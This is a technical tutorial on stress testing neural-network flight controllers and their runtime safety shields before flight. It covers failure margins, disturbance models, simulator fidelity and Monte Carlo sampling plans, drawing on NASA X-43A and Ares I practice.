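# Stress Testing Learned Flight Controllers for Rare Failures Before Flight

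## What a learned flight controller and its safety shield are

A learned flight controller is a program that steers an aircraft or spacecraft using behaviour it learned in training instead of rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers, and is usually trained in simulation. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the network will do in every situation, so designers often pair it with a safety shield, a second component that checks each command during flight and changes or replaces unsafe ones. Stress testing means searching, before flight, for conditions under which this pair fails and estimating how often those conditions will arise. Most of it happens in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage.

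### The feedback loop

Every flight controller, learned or not, works in a loop. The vehicle's state is its position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates. Sensors measure parts of that state, and software turns the measurements into an estimate. The controller maps the estimate to a command, such as a thrust or a torque. The actuators carry out the command, and the vehicle moves to a new state. The loop then repeats, often many times a second.

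Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of the loop in roughly this form:

x′ = x + δ · (F(x) + B·u(x) + w)

x is the current state, x′ is the next state and δ is the time step. F(x) is the rate at which the state would change without control, u(x) is the network's command, and the matrix B determines which parts of the state the command drives. The last term, w, is a disturbance such as a gust. In the formula, the network's input is the true state, but in flight it is only the estimate, so sensor errors also affect the command.

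Each command changes the situation the controller meets next, so a small error can die out or grow over successive steps. A test that feeds the controller recorded sensor data cannot show this, because the data do not change in response to its commands. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) criticize traditional spacecraft testing for relying on such data and insist on closed-loop testing at every stage. They also note that control is layered, with inner loops that drive motors and outer loops that set where to point or go. The network they flew on a small satellite set attitude waypoints, and the satellite's attitude control system drove the reaction wheels.

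### How training produces the controller

Most learned flight controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a large scale. In each simulated flight, the network receives an observation, outputs an action and receives a reward, a number from a scoring function that the designers wrote. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Many algorithms use two networks, an arrangement that *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes as common. The "actor" issues the commands and is the only network needed in flight. The "critic" estimates the total reward still to come, giving less weight to later rewards, and its estimates guide the changes to the actor.

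Training takes thousands to millions of simulated flights, so designers simplify the simulator to make it fast. They sometimes start with a textbook model of the vehicle and refine the controller on a more detailed model later. A controller that does well in simulation can still fail on the real vehicle if the simulator omits some of the sensor noise, actuator limits or dynamics.

Learning normally stops before flight. According to Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, the trained network is typically static and deterministic, so identical observations produce identical actions. It is also small, usually with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each, which suits the modest computers on board. Because the controller is deterministic, the randomness in a simulated flight comes from the disturbances. A tester who records the disturbances that led to a failure can therefore replay it and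 look for the cause, provided the simulator and its timing are also repeatable.

In test flights from 2006 to 2008, NASA and Boeing flew a modified F-15B whose networks kept adapting in the air instead of staying fixed. Emami and colleagues report that when the team introduced control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations, and that the programme left NASA concerned about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions. Testing in advance is also less useful for an adapting controller, because the network changes somewhat after it passes the tests.

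### The safety shield

The shield sits between the controller and the actuators. Engineers also call it runtime assurance, a safety filter or a guardrail. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a function that takes the current state and the desired command and returns the actual command, which should stay as close to the desired one as safety permits. This definition applies however the controller works, even if the controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's shield, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rolled the wings level and pulled up.

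A shield has to distinguish safe states from those that are merely allowed. A state is allowed if the vehicle is within its limits at that moment, but it is safe only if some available sequence of commands keeps the vehicle within those limits from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. The shield must act before the vehicle reaches such a state.

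Shields can intervene by switching controllers or by filtering commands. A switching shield hands over to a simpler, trusted backup controller, which may perform a single rescue manoeuvre or continue the mission in a plainer way. A filtering shield keeps the learned controller running and solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the command closest to the learned controller's output that satisfies the safety conditions. Switching is easier to build and to explain to a pilot, but it can be abrupt, and a shield that switches back and forth near a limit can wear out the actuators. Filtering is smoother and handles several limits at once, but it needs more computation.

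Shields also differ in how they judge safety. Some check explicit limits, which engineers work out beforehand as a formula for the safe region that the shield evaluates in flight. This check is quick, but the region is hard to compute for complicated vehicles, and the computed version may be much smaller than the true one. Other shields simulate the backup manoeuvre forward from the present state and check that it stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a hover or a holding circle. Prediction works better for complicated vehicles and changing surroundings, but it needs an accurate forecast, and the forecast becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it reaches. The two choices can be combined in any way, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues list applications of every combination.

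| | Switch to a backup controller | Alter the command minimally |
|---|---|---|
| **Check explicit limits** | Hand over near the edge of a precomputed safe region (lane keeping in cars) | Restrict commands by a formula; no backup controller needed (a test bed for robot swarms) |
| **Predict the trajectory** | Hand over when the simulated rescue is about to become impossible (Auto GCAS) | Restrict commands so that the simulated rescue stays possible (collision avoidance for fixed-wing aircraft) |

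The usual formula for a filter with explicit limits is a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the region h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. At the edge α(h) is zero, h may not fall at all, and the state cannot cross.

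For a spacecraft closing at speed v on an object at distance d, with a maximum acceleration of 1 in either direction, h = 2d − v² works because it reaches zero when full braking would just stop the craft in time. With α(h) = h and a distance of 2, the filter permits forward thrust up to half the maximum at speed 1, and only full braking at speed 2. The hard part in practice is finding an h for which some available command always satisfies the condition.

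With a suitable h, the guarantee is a theorem about the model of the vehicle. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues state that it no longer holds when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model, and bad sensor data or a late intervention can also make a shield fail. They do not regard a shield as a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

### Why rare failures are hard to see

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and an average is a poor way to detect rare events. Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful flight and −1,000 for a crash. A controller that crashes once in 100,000 flights scores only about 1 per cent lower than one that never crashes, and ordinary variation between flights can easily hide that difference. Commercial aviation, for comparison, calls an event extremely improbable only at around one in a billion flight hours. Rare failures also tend to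 need a particular combination of circumstances. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The system's failures involved complex motion of the lead vehicle, and a search algorithm found them when ordinary sampling rarely would have.

A learned controller's behaviour can also change abruptly between similar inputs. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) mention the well-known finding that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a trained network misclassify it. Flight controllers often receive about a dozen measurements instead of an image, so the finding applies only partly to them. But some controllers choose between discrete options, and a tiny change in the input can change which option they choose. In one of the report's benchmarks, an aircraft collision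 avoidance system, networks score nine possible instructions to the pilot and the system selects the one with the highest score.

In the same benchmark, a small change in the starting descent rate can lead to failure. With another aircraft about 130 feet below and the pilot responding at a moderate rate, verification tools proved that the system keeps the two apart when the upper aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, but found a violation at 25.5 feet per second. The network need not have behaved erratically, since a faster descent leaves less room to level off. But a tester who tried only the slower descents would have seen no failures.

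Timing can also affect whether a controller meets its requirement. Three tools proved that a network balancing a pendulum meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which models the same network as acting continuously, found that it does not.

Formal proof would be the obvious remedy because it covers every starting state in a given set at once. The usual method computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach, and checks that this set never includes an unsafe one. To guarantee that no reachable state is missed, the computed set has to be somewhat too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery controller, gives this build-up of error as the reason such tools are limited to finite time horizons. If the enlarged set includes an unsafe state, the vehicle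 may not actually be able to reach it, so the result neither proves safety nor demonstrates a failure.

A comparison by Sasaki and colleagues shows the state of the art in 2026. They ran four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks, with networks of at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, over horizons from under a second to 40 seconds. Two tools proved that a quadrotor reaches its target altitude within 5 seconds. One took about half a minute, and the other, which split the starting states into 1,024 pieces, took nearly an hour. No tool could prove that a spacecraft approaching another keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds from all the specified starting states, although simulations looked fine. The longest horizon that any tool settled for a full set of starting states was 20 seconds, for a cart on a spring. Akinwande and colleagues, who call scalability "the central obstacle",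 tested a new method on simplified, discrete-time versions of 12 problems from an earlier edition of this suite. It solved 10, but neither it nor any tool they compared could settle the quadrotor or the spacecraft problem.

The feedback loop seems to be a bigger obstacle to verifying flight controllers than the network is. The spacecraft benchmark's network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which is well within the size range of networks that fly. Verifiers can handle larger networks when they check the network alone, though even this easier task "remains an open problem" according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The quadrotor proof covers 50 commands, while a ten-minute flight at the same rate has 6,000.

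A barrier function that holds for the whole loop, however, gives a guarantee without a time limit. Some designers train the controller together with a barrier function so that a verifier can check the result. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) covers this approach. It works for controllers designed to be provable, but anyone given a finished controller of another kind will mostly have to test it.

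### Three questions a tester can ask

Testers usually treat the controller as a black box. They choose the disturbances, run the simulator and check whether the flight fails. W denotes the whole sequence of disturbances in one simulated flight, and the disturbance model p(W) gives the probability of each sequence in real flight. The Stanford AI Lab post distinguishes three testing goals.

- **Can it fail?** The tester looks for any W that ends in failure, a task known as falsification. It needs no disturbance model, and one example settles the matter.
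- **What is its likeliest failure?** Among all the sequences that end in failure, the tester looks for the one with the highest p(W).
- **How probable is failure?** The tester estimates the total probability of all the failing sequences together.

A search may find a failure that requires a gust no aircraft will ever meet, which shows that the controller can fail but not whether it will. A search that finds no failure proves little by itself, and the Stanford post lists how much confidence it should give as an open problem. The probability of the most likely failure can also be far lower than the total probability of failure. If one failing sequence has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others have a probability of one in 100 million each, the controller will fail about once in 10,000 flights. Repairing the most likely failure would remove only about 1 per cent of that risk.

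## Defining failure, disturbances and the simulator

Answering any of the three questions requires a definition of failure, a disturbance model and a simulator. The tester chooses these before the first simulated flight, and a poor choice can make a dangerous controller look safe even if every later step is correct.

### From a requirement to a failure margin

The small satellite on which Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues flew their network had to keep a sensor at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. A simulator has both directions at every step, so the tester can compute the angle θ between them from the dot product of two unit vectors, which equals cos θ. *Star-Tracker-Constrained Attitude MPC for CubeSats* (2026) writes a similar requirement as an upper limit on this product that must hold throughout a manoeuvre. Subtracting 45 degrees from θ gives the clearance at one moment, and the failure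 margin of the whole flight is the smallest clearance:

m = min over t of (θ(t) − 45°)

The margin is the smallest angle between the sensor and the Sun during the flight, minus the 45-degree limit. If the angle never falls below 52 degrees, the margin is 7 degrees. If it drops to 44 degrees for a single step, the margin is −1 degree and the flight fails. A pass or fail result would not distinguish a flight that came within half a degree of the limit from one that stayed 60 degrees clear. The angle has to come from the simulated vehicle's true attitude, because the onboard estimate might read 46 degrees when the true angle is 43, and a margin based on the estimate would pass a failing flight.

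Requirements with several parts need rules for combining margins. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual tool, signal temporal logic, which is a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Every formula has a robustness, a number that can serve as the failure margin. "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest, while "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger.

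One example is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A clearance is the separation in one direction minus its threshold. Enough separation in either direction avoids the failure, so the margin at each moment is the larger of the two clearances. Aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet apart vertically have clearances of −100 and 150 feet, so the margin is 150 feet.

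A requirement that something eventually happens also needs a deadline, as in "reach the goal within 100 seconds". No simulated flight of finite length can violate "reach the goal at some point".

When a failure margin combines different quantities, the one with the largest numbers tends to dominate, so scale matters. *Learning About Ares I from Monte Carlo Simulation* (Hanson and Hall, 2008) describes how engineers scaled structural loads on Ares I, a crewed rocket that NASA was designing in the 2000s. They computed a load indicator at 67 places on the rocket, scaled so that a value of about 1 meant the load had exceeded both the limit and its safety margin. One minus the highest of these values would be a single failure margin for the whole structure.

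### Definitions that are too loose or too strict

The satellite also had to point within 30 degrees of a target. About 1,250 seconds into the test in orbit, it turned more than 30 degrees away from the target to stay clear of the Sun. The flight passes if the failure margin covers only the Sun limit, but fails if the failure margin is the smaller of the Sun and pointing margins.

The Sun limit alone is too loose, because a useless controller that always pointed away from the Sun would pass. Adding the pointing limit makes some flights impossible to pass. When the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no direction is both within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun, so every possible controller fails. A worst-case search would keep returning such flights, and the tester would learn nothing about the network from them. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues distinguish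 hard constraints, which the vehicle must never violate, from soft ones, which it may violate when it has no alternative. Using that distinction, the tester could always apply the Sun limit and apply the pointing limit only when the two are compatible.

A vehicle can also break a limit without suffering the harm the limit guards against. The satellite's exclusion zone included a buffer beyond the sensor's field of view, and aircraft can have a near mid-air collision without touching. Such limits give useful early warning, but a reviewer may mistake the probability of breaking one for the probability of losing the vehicle. The tester can avoid this by computing the margin to the limit and the margin to the harm from the same simulated flights.

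A test can miss a brief failure, however well failure is defined, if it samples the simulation too coarsely in time. NASA's X-43A, an unmanned aircraft under conventional control, flew at nearly seven and nearly ten times the speed of sound in 2004. Baumann, Bahm and colleagues report in *The X-43A Six Degree of Freedom Monte Carlo Analysis* that the team stored most simulation data at 10 samples a second or fewer to save space. But they took the maximum and minimum values from a temporary record with 100 samples a second, which was less likely to miss a brief excursion.

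A stress test needs a definition of failure separate from the training reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), safety claims depend on whether the designers penalised violations of a limit, constrained them on average or enforced the limit with a filter in flight. If the designers only penalised violations, occasional ones barely lower the average reward, so the test has to count them directly.

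### Building the disturbance model

The list of quantities to vary for the X-43A had 286 entries. These included 12 for the aircraft's motion and position as it left its booster rocket, 66 for its actuators, 48 for the winds, and 105 for errors in its gyros, accelerometers and navigation start-up.

Baumann and colleagues say the distributions came from measurement error, the spread of test data and engineering judgement. The distribution for the aircraft's mass was easy to set because the team could weigh the aircraft. Data on vertical winds over the ocean were sparse, so the team adopted a worst-case value of 10 feet per second as the three-standard-deviation limit.

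Better wind data exist near launch sites. *Simulation of ground winds time series for the NASA Crew Launch Vehicle* (Adelfang, 2008) describes a model, based on measurements from a 150-metre tower at Cape Canaveral, that generates winds that vary over time with realistic turbulence. A cruder model that drew an independent gust at every step would almost never produce a long push in one direction, because the gusts would largely cancel.

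Some gust models do not include probabilities. Leahy (2008), in *Discrete Gust Model for Launch Vehicle Assessments*, contrasts random gust models with a single gust of fixed size and shape. NASA used a 9-metre-per-second gust between 60 and 300 metres long for Apollo and the Space Shuttle. Simulating such a gust can show whether a vehicle survives it, but not how often the vehicle will meet a gust that severe.

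The shape of each distribution matters too. The X-43A team mostly drew values uniformly between a minimum and a maximum, which produces more flights with several quantities near their extremes, and they cut off their bell curves at three standard deviations. These choices helped to show whether the aircraft could cope with difficult combinations, but they are unsuitable for estimating the probability of a rare failure, because they may produce values near the limits far too often and never produce values beyond them.

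In the notation of the previous section, the total probability of failure is:

P(failure) = sum of p(W) over every W that ends in failure

For continuous disturbances the sum becomes an integral. The simulator and the failure margin determine which sequences belong in the sum, and p determines how much each contributes. An error in p therefore affects every probability the campaign produces, and a larger campaign does not reduce that error. Hanson and Beard (2010), in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, recommend large numbers of simulated flights only if the model and its uncertainties are right, since "otherwise we are just playing with incorrect statistics".

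### Quantities that vary and quantities that are merely unknown

Hanson and Beard separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about quantities that differ from flight to flight, such as the change in the wind after the last measurement. Epistemic uncertainty is about quantities with a single value that hardly changes between flights but that nobody knows exactly, such as the coefficient that relates airflow to the turning force on the vehicle.

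If every simulated flight in a Monte Carlo campaign uses new random values for both the vehicle's fixed properties and the conditions that vary between flights, the resulting failure rate is ambiguous. A rate of 1 per cent might mean that every vehicle fails once in 100 flights. It might also mean that one possible vehicle in 100 fails on every flight, and the programme may be about to build that vehicle.

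Mixing them can also hide a bad vehicle's high failure rate. In an invented example, 5 per cent of the vehicles a factory might assemble are sluggish and fail on 2 per cent of flights, while the rest almost never fail. The combined failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which satisfies a requirement of at most 0.135 per cent, but a flight in a sluggish vehicle is about 15 times as likely to fail as the requirement permits.

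Engineers resolve much of their uncertainty about a vehicle before launch. They fire the engine on a test stand, weigh the components and test a small motor to estimate how fast the solid fuel burns. On launch day, they measure wind and temperature. Hanson and Beard therefore fix the quantities that will be known for a particular vehicle and draw at random only those still unknown on flight day. To cover the range of vehicles that might be built, they model a few extreme ones and test each separately.

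The heavy/slow model has the worst payload performance and leaves the launch pad most sluggishly. The light/fast model meets the highest air pressure, heating and acceleration. Hanson and Hall give the figures behind the heavy/slow Ares I. A change of one standard deviation in the first stage's burn rate alters the payload by 317 pounds. The corresponding figures are 273 for upper-stage thrust, 228 for that engine's efficiency and 153 for drag, and four masses have smaller effects. Treating the effects as independent, the engineers combined them as a root sum of squares:

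σ = √(317² + 273² + 228² + 153² + …) ≈ 516 pounds

They wanted a vehicle worse than 99.73 per cent of those that might be built. On a bell curve, that is 2.782 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a payload shortfall of 1,437 pounds. Many combinations of parts would produce this shortfall, and they chose the most probable one, in which the quantities that most affect payload move furthest from their averages. If all the quantities follow bell curves, the burn rate is about 1.7 standard deviations low, while the mass of the section between the stages hardly changes.

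The worst vehicle and season depend on the failure margin. The highest acceleration in upper-stage flight came from a hybrid with a heavy, slow first stage and a light, fast upper stage. Air pressure on the rocket peaked in July, but that pressure multiplied by the rocket's angle to the airflow, which indicates bending loads, was highest in February because of the winds.

Hanson and Beard make an exception for fixed unknowns that mainly affect flight control, such as vibration frequencies and fuel sloshing. They leave these in the random draw because their combined effects are highly nonlinear, and a separate campaign for every combination would take too many flights. They also advise testing each one separately to find any that the vehicle is especially sensitive to. Both practices suit a learned controller, since a tester can rarely predict by inspecting the network how it will respond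 to a combination of errors.

### How much the simulator should include

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) lists four functions a simulator must offer the tester: load a starting state, advance one step under a given disturbance, report whether the run has ended, and report whether it has failed. Some simulators offer less. The Stanford AI Lab post mentions a test of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers could control only the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. The X-43A team set the seed explicitly so that they could repeat any flight.

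A more detailed simulator reproduces more kinds of failure but completes fewer flights in the same time. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues ran thousands of flights with textbook equations, ten with the satellite's processor in the loop, and eight with its control hardware as well. When failures occur once in a million flights, only a fast simulator can produce enough of them for statistical analysis.

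The details a tester can leave out of a simulator depend on the failure. Hanson and Hall compared a simplified simulation, in which the rocket always points in the intended direction, with a full one that includes rotation and flight control. The largest bending loads were considerably higher in the full simulation, because an attitude error of a degree or two matters a great deal at high air pressure. A simulator that assumes perfect pointing is fast, but it omits the pointing errors that a flight controller test is meant to find.

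The full Ares I simulator also left out some effects. It used time steps of 0.005 seconds to capture the rocket's vibrations, but left extreme gusts and the interaction between bending and airflow to the structural specialists. Such omissions are safe only if someone else analyzes the missing effects, which can't be arranged for effects that nobody expects. When the X-43A's engine door opened in flight, the nose pitched up, although the simulation had predicted it would pitch down.

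A common compromise is to search in the fast simulator and rerun the failures in the detailed one. This removes false alarms, but it cannot find failures that never occurred in the fast simulator. Rerunning near misses and a random sample of successful flights may catch some of these.

### Where faults and delays enter the loop

A disturbance should enter the simulated loop at the point where it would enter the real one, because the entry point determines which components it affects. Most of the examples below come from the X-43A and Ares I models.

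| Point of entry | Drawn once per flight | Changes during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Gyro bias, misalignment | Noise at every step |
| Onboard computer | Error in the initial position estimate | Delay between measurement and command |
| Actuators | Maximum speed, damping | An actuator that jams partway through |
| Vehicle | Mass, centre of gravity | Sloshing fuel |
| Surroundings | Month, which sets the air density | Wind and gusts |

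If the controller and the shield share one state estimate, a gyro bias affects both. A tester who adds the bias only to the controller's input leaves the shield with perfect information and overstates the protection the shield gives.

A shield with a correct formula can still fail if its response is delayed. The previous section's spacecraft, with h = 2d − v², has h = 0 at distance 2 and speed 2. If braking starts 0.1 time units late, the craft moves 0.2 closer, h falls to −0.4, and the craft can no longer stop in time. Tests on the real processor can expose timing problems that a textbook simulation omits. In such tests, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues found that their network had to issue commands less often so that the satellite could settle between manoeuvres.

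Testers must also decide whether to simulate component faults. The X-43A team modelled none, because most components had no backup. Ares I was to carry a crew, so its engineers simulated failures such as steering actuators that jammed in place, swung to their limit or returned to the centre. Because a fault can occur at any time, they used a Monte Carlo campaign to generate the range of conditions in which one might occur. If testers inject a fault into every simulated flight, they measure the probability of failure given that fault, which they must multiply by the probability of the fault itself. If a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000 and the controller and shield fail on one in 50 of those, the fault contributes two failures per million flights.

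### A running example

The following sections apply their methods to one invented example, in which a learned controller flies with a switching shield and a backup controller. A single number, Z, describes the severity of each simulated flight. Large positive and large negative values represent two different kinds of difficult conditions. Z follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 95 per cent of flights have a Z between −2 and 2.

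If Z exceeds 4.75, the shield switches to the backup controller too late. If Z falls below −5.0, the shield switches in time but the backup controller saturates, meaning that it needs more force than the actuators can deliver. The failure margin is the distance to the nearer threshold:

m(Z) = min(4.75 − Z, Z + 5.0)

| Failure mode | Condition | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Shield switches too late | Z > 4.75 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ |
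| Backup controller saturates | Z < −5.0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Either | | about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The pair fails about once in 770,000 flights, and late switching accounts for 78 per cent of the failures. A real tester would face hundreds of disturbances instead of one and would not know the thresholds or the probabilities. Here the true answer is known, so the reader can check each method's findings against it.

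The example also shows how sensitive a rare failure's probability is to the disturbance model. If the true standard deviation of Z were 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eight times as high. If the tester cut off the bell curve at three standard deviations, as the X-43A team did with theirs, the calculated probability would be exactly zero.

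## Random sampling: how many simulated flights are needed and what they show

The plainest way to estimate how often the controller and shield will fail is to simulate many flights with randomly drawn disturbances and count the failures. Such a Monte Carlo campaign has four steps:

1. Draw a complete sequence of disturbances, W, from the disturbance model.
2. Simulate the flight under W to its end and record the failure margin.
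3. Repeat this N times and count the k flights whose margin is zero or below.
4. Compute an upper bound, the highest failure probability still reasonably compatible with k failures in N flights.

The last step is necessary because a second campaign with new random draws would probably produce a different k.

The number of flights needed for a given precision is the same whether the tester varies ten disturbances or a thousand, since each flight still ends in a pass or a failure. Ouellette (2025), in *Using Importance Sampling Monte Carlo to Analyze Aircraft Takeoff and Landing*, varied 131 quantities at once in 2,000 simulated takeoffs of the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic research aircraft.

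### From a count to a bound

If 5 of 2,000 simulated flights fail, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is 0.25 per cent. Hanson and Beard use this example to show how little that estimate guarantees.

If each flight fails independently with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures in N flights is the binomial formula:

P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

If the failure rate p is exactly 0.25 per cent, 2,000 flights produce exactly 5 failures only about 18 per cent of the time, and any count from 2 to 8 is unsurprising. If p were 0.28 per cent, half of all such campaigns would show 5 or fewer failures. The chance of 5 or fewer failures drops to 10 per cent only when p reaches 0.463 per cent. Five failures in 2,000 flights therefore support an upper limit of 0.463 per cent on the failure rate at 90 per cent confidence, nearly twice the observed rate.

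In general, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) = β

where β is the risk of error the tester accepts, 10 per cent in this case. The 90 per cent refers to the procedure. The true failure rate is a fixed number, and if many testers ran independent campaigns and computed their bounds this way, at most 10 per cent of them would get a bound below it.

When no flight fails, only P(0) remains and the equation becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = β. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small, gives the zero-failure rule:

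N = ln(1/β) / p

To show with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs 2.3/p simulated flights without a failure. The number rises to 3/p for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/p for 99 per cent. Raising confidence from 90 to 99 per cent only doubles the number of flights, while showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

A small batch of flights can establish little about rare failures. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues ran ten flights with their satellite's processor in the loop. Even if all ten succeeded, the rule would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 21 per cent.

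### Accepting a bad design and rejecting a good one

Consumer risk is the chance that a pass/fail test accepts a design that does not meet its requirement, and producer risk is the chance that it rejects a design that does. NASA requirements typically set a limit on the failure rate and a consumer risk of 10 per cent, but do not specify a producer risk.

A sampling plan fixes the number of flights and the number of failures allowed. Hanson and Beard calculated the plans below for a limit of 0.135 per cent, the share of a bell curve that lies more than three standard deviations above its mean. The last column, which follows from the same binomial formula, shows how good a design must be to pass reliably.

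| Failures allowed | Flights needed | Consumer risk at the limit | True failure rate that gives a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,705 | 10% | 0.006% |
| 1 | 2,880 | 10% | 0.018% |
| 2 | 3,941 | 10% | 0.028% |
| 10 | 11,410 | 10% | 0.062% |

The zero-failure plan needs the fewest simulated flights but is the most likely to reject a good design. A design that fails half as often as the limit allows will still fail the test about two times in three, and a design needs a failure rate of about 1/22 of the limit or lower to pass at least nine times in ten. Since a failed test may send engineers back to retrain a controller that was good enough, it is often better to run a few thousand more simulated flights under a plan that allows some failures.

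The tester can also limit both the risk of passing a bad design and the risk of failing a good one. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 0.25 per cent, and a design with a rate of 0.125 per cent ought to pass, the smallest plan that limits both risks to 10 per cent has 7,579 flights and allows up to 13 failures. Larger tests distinguish good designs from bad ones more reliably. For a limit of 0.27 per cent, a design with a true rate of 0.20 per cent fails a 2,000-flight test about 75 per cent of the time, a 20,000-flight test about 25 per cent of the time, and a 200,000-flight test almost never. NASA distributes spreadsheets that calculate such plans from a required reliability and an accepted risk, as described in *Statistical Sampling Plan Calculators*.

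The tester has to fix the plan before looking at the results. Suppose a tester runs 1,705 flights, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 2,880 flights, where one failure is allowed. Each plan alone has a consumer risk of 10 per cent, but a design exactly at the limit can now pass with either no failures in the first 1,705 flights, or one failure in those flights and none in the remaining 1,175. Its probability of passing is therefore about 15 per cent. Some statistical plans allow for early looks, but the tester must choose one at the outset.

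### Using the measured margins

Order statistics, the values of a sample sorted by size, keep some of the information that a pass/fail count discards, without any assumption about the distribution's shape.

To estimate the air pressure that a rocket will exceed on at most 0.135 per cent of flights, designers can take the highest pressure in 1,705 simulated flights. This estimate is too low only if all 1,705 flights stayed below the true level, which has a probability of 0.99865 to the power of 1,705, or 10 per cent. The second-highest pressure in 2,880 flights also has a 10 per cent chance of being too low. The arithmetic is the same as for the sampling plans, with "exceeds this pressure" in place of "fails".

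Because 2,000 flights is between the two plans, Hanson and Beard interpolate. They start from the second-highest value and add 0.749 of the gap between it and the highest. A spreadsheet's percentile function would usually give too low an answer on the same values, because it doesn't account for consumer risk.

A tester interested in failure margins uses the lowest values instead. In the running example, the lowest margin in 2,000 flights is typically about 1.3. The tester can say with 90 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.12 per cent of flights come closer to failure than that. The tester cannot tell from order statistics how many of those flights fail.

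Sampling plans based on measured margins need fewer flights than pass/fail plans, but they assume a shape for the distribution. Johnson and White (2012) compared the two in *Probabilistic Requirements (Partial) Verification Methods Best Practices Improvement*. They required a failure rate of at most 0.5 per cent, with a consumer risk of 10 per cent, and at least an 80 per cent chance of passing for a design that fails 0.1 per cent of the time. The pass/fail plan needs 777 flights with at most one failure. If the margins follow a bell curve, 88 flights are enough, or 18 if the tester knows the curve's standard deviation.

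The saving comes from testing the average margin instead of counting failures, which can distinguish a good design from a bad one even if no flight fails. A design passes if its average margin is at least 2.886 standard deviations above zero. If the margins follow a bell curve, a bad design with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent has an average 2.576 standard deviations above zero, and a good design with a rate of 0.1 per cent has an average 3.09 above, so the pass mark lies between them.

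Plans based on measurements depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Johnson and White checked published plans for several distributions by simulating each campaign 100,000 times. Most performed as stated, but for strongly skewed distributions the plans based on measurements needed more flights than pass/fail testing, 4,368 in one case. A published plan for the inverse Gaussian, a mildly skewed distribution, contained a mathematical error and accepted bad designs 38 per cent of the time instead of the intended 10. When they applied the bell-curve plan to the same skewed data, it accepted only 2 per cent of bad designs but rejected 74 per cent of good ones.

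They advise working out the pass/fail plan first and using it if the computing budget allows. Otherwise, the tester should fit candidate distributions to as many flights as the budget covers, and if none fits, revise the budget or the requirement. For a learned controller in a fast simulator, 777 flights take very little computing time, so there is seldom a reason to assume a distribution. There is more reason to do so with hardware in the loop, where a flight may take as long as a real one, but a few dozen flights are too few to verify the shape of a distribution far from its centre.

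### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extrapolating from a fitted distribution is most tempting when the required failure rate is far too low to measure by counting failures in the campaign. If 2,000 simulated flights all stay well inside the limit and the required failure rate is one in a million, Hanson and Beard think it makes sense to fit a distribution to the results and read off where it reaches that rate, although they warn that the uncertainty is considerable.

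In *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis*, Hanson, Hill and Beard describe how engineers on the Ares I programme set the rocket's abort triggers, the attitude errors and rotation rates beyond which the onboard computer would recommend that the crew escape. A trigger had to be far enough outside normal flight that the probability of a false alarm was about one in a million. The engineers fitted a bell curve to 2,000 simulated flights without faults and put the trigger at the one-in-a-million point. When they ran another 2,000 flights, changing only the random seeds, they got false aborts.

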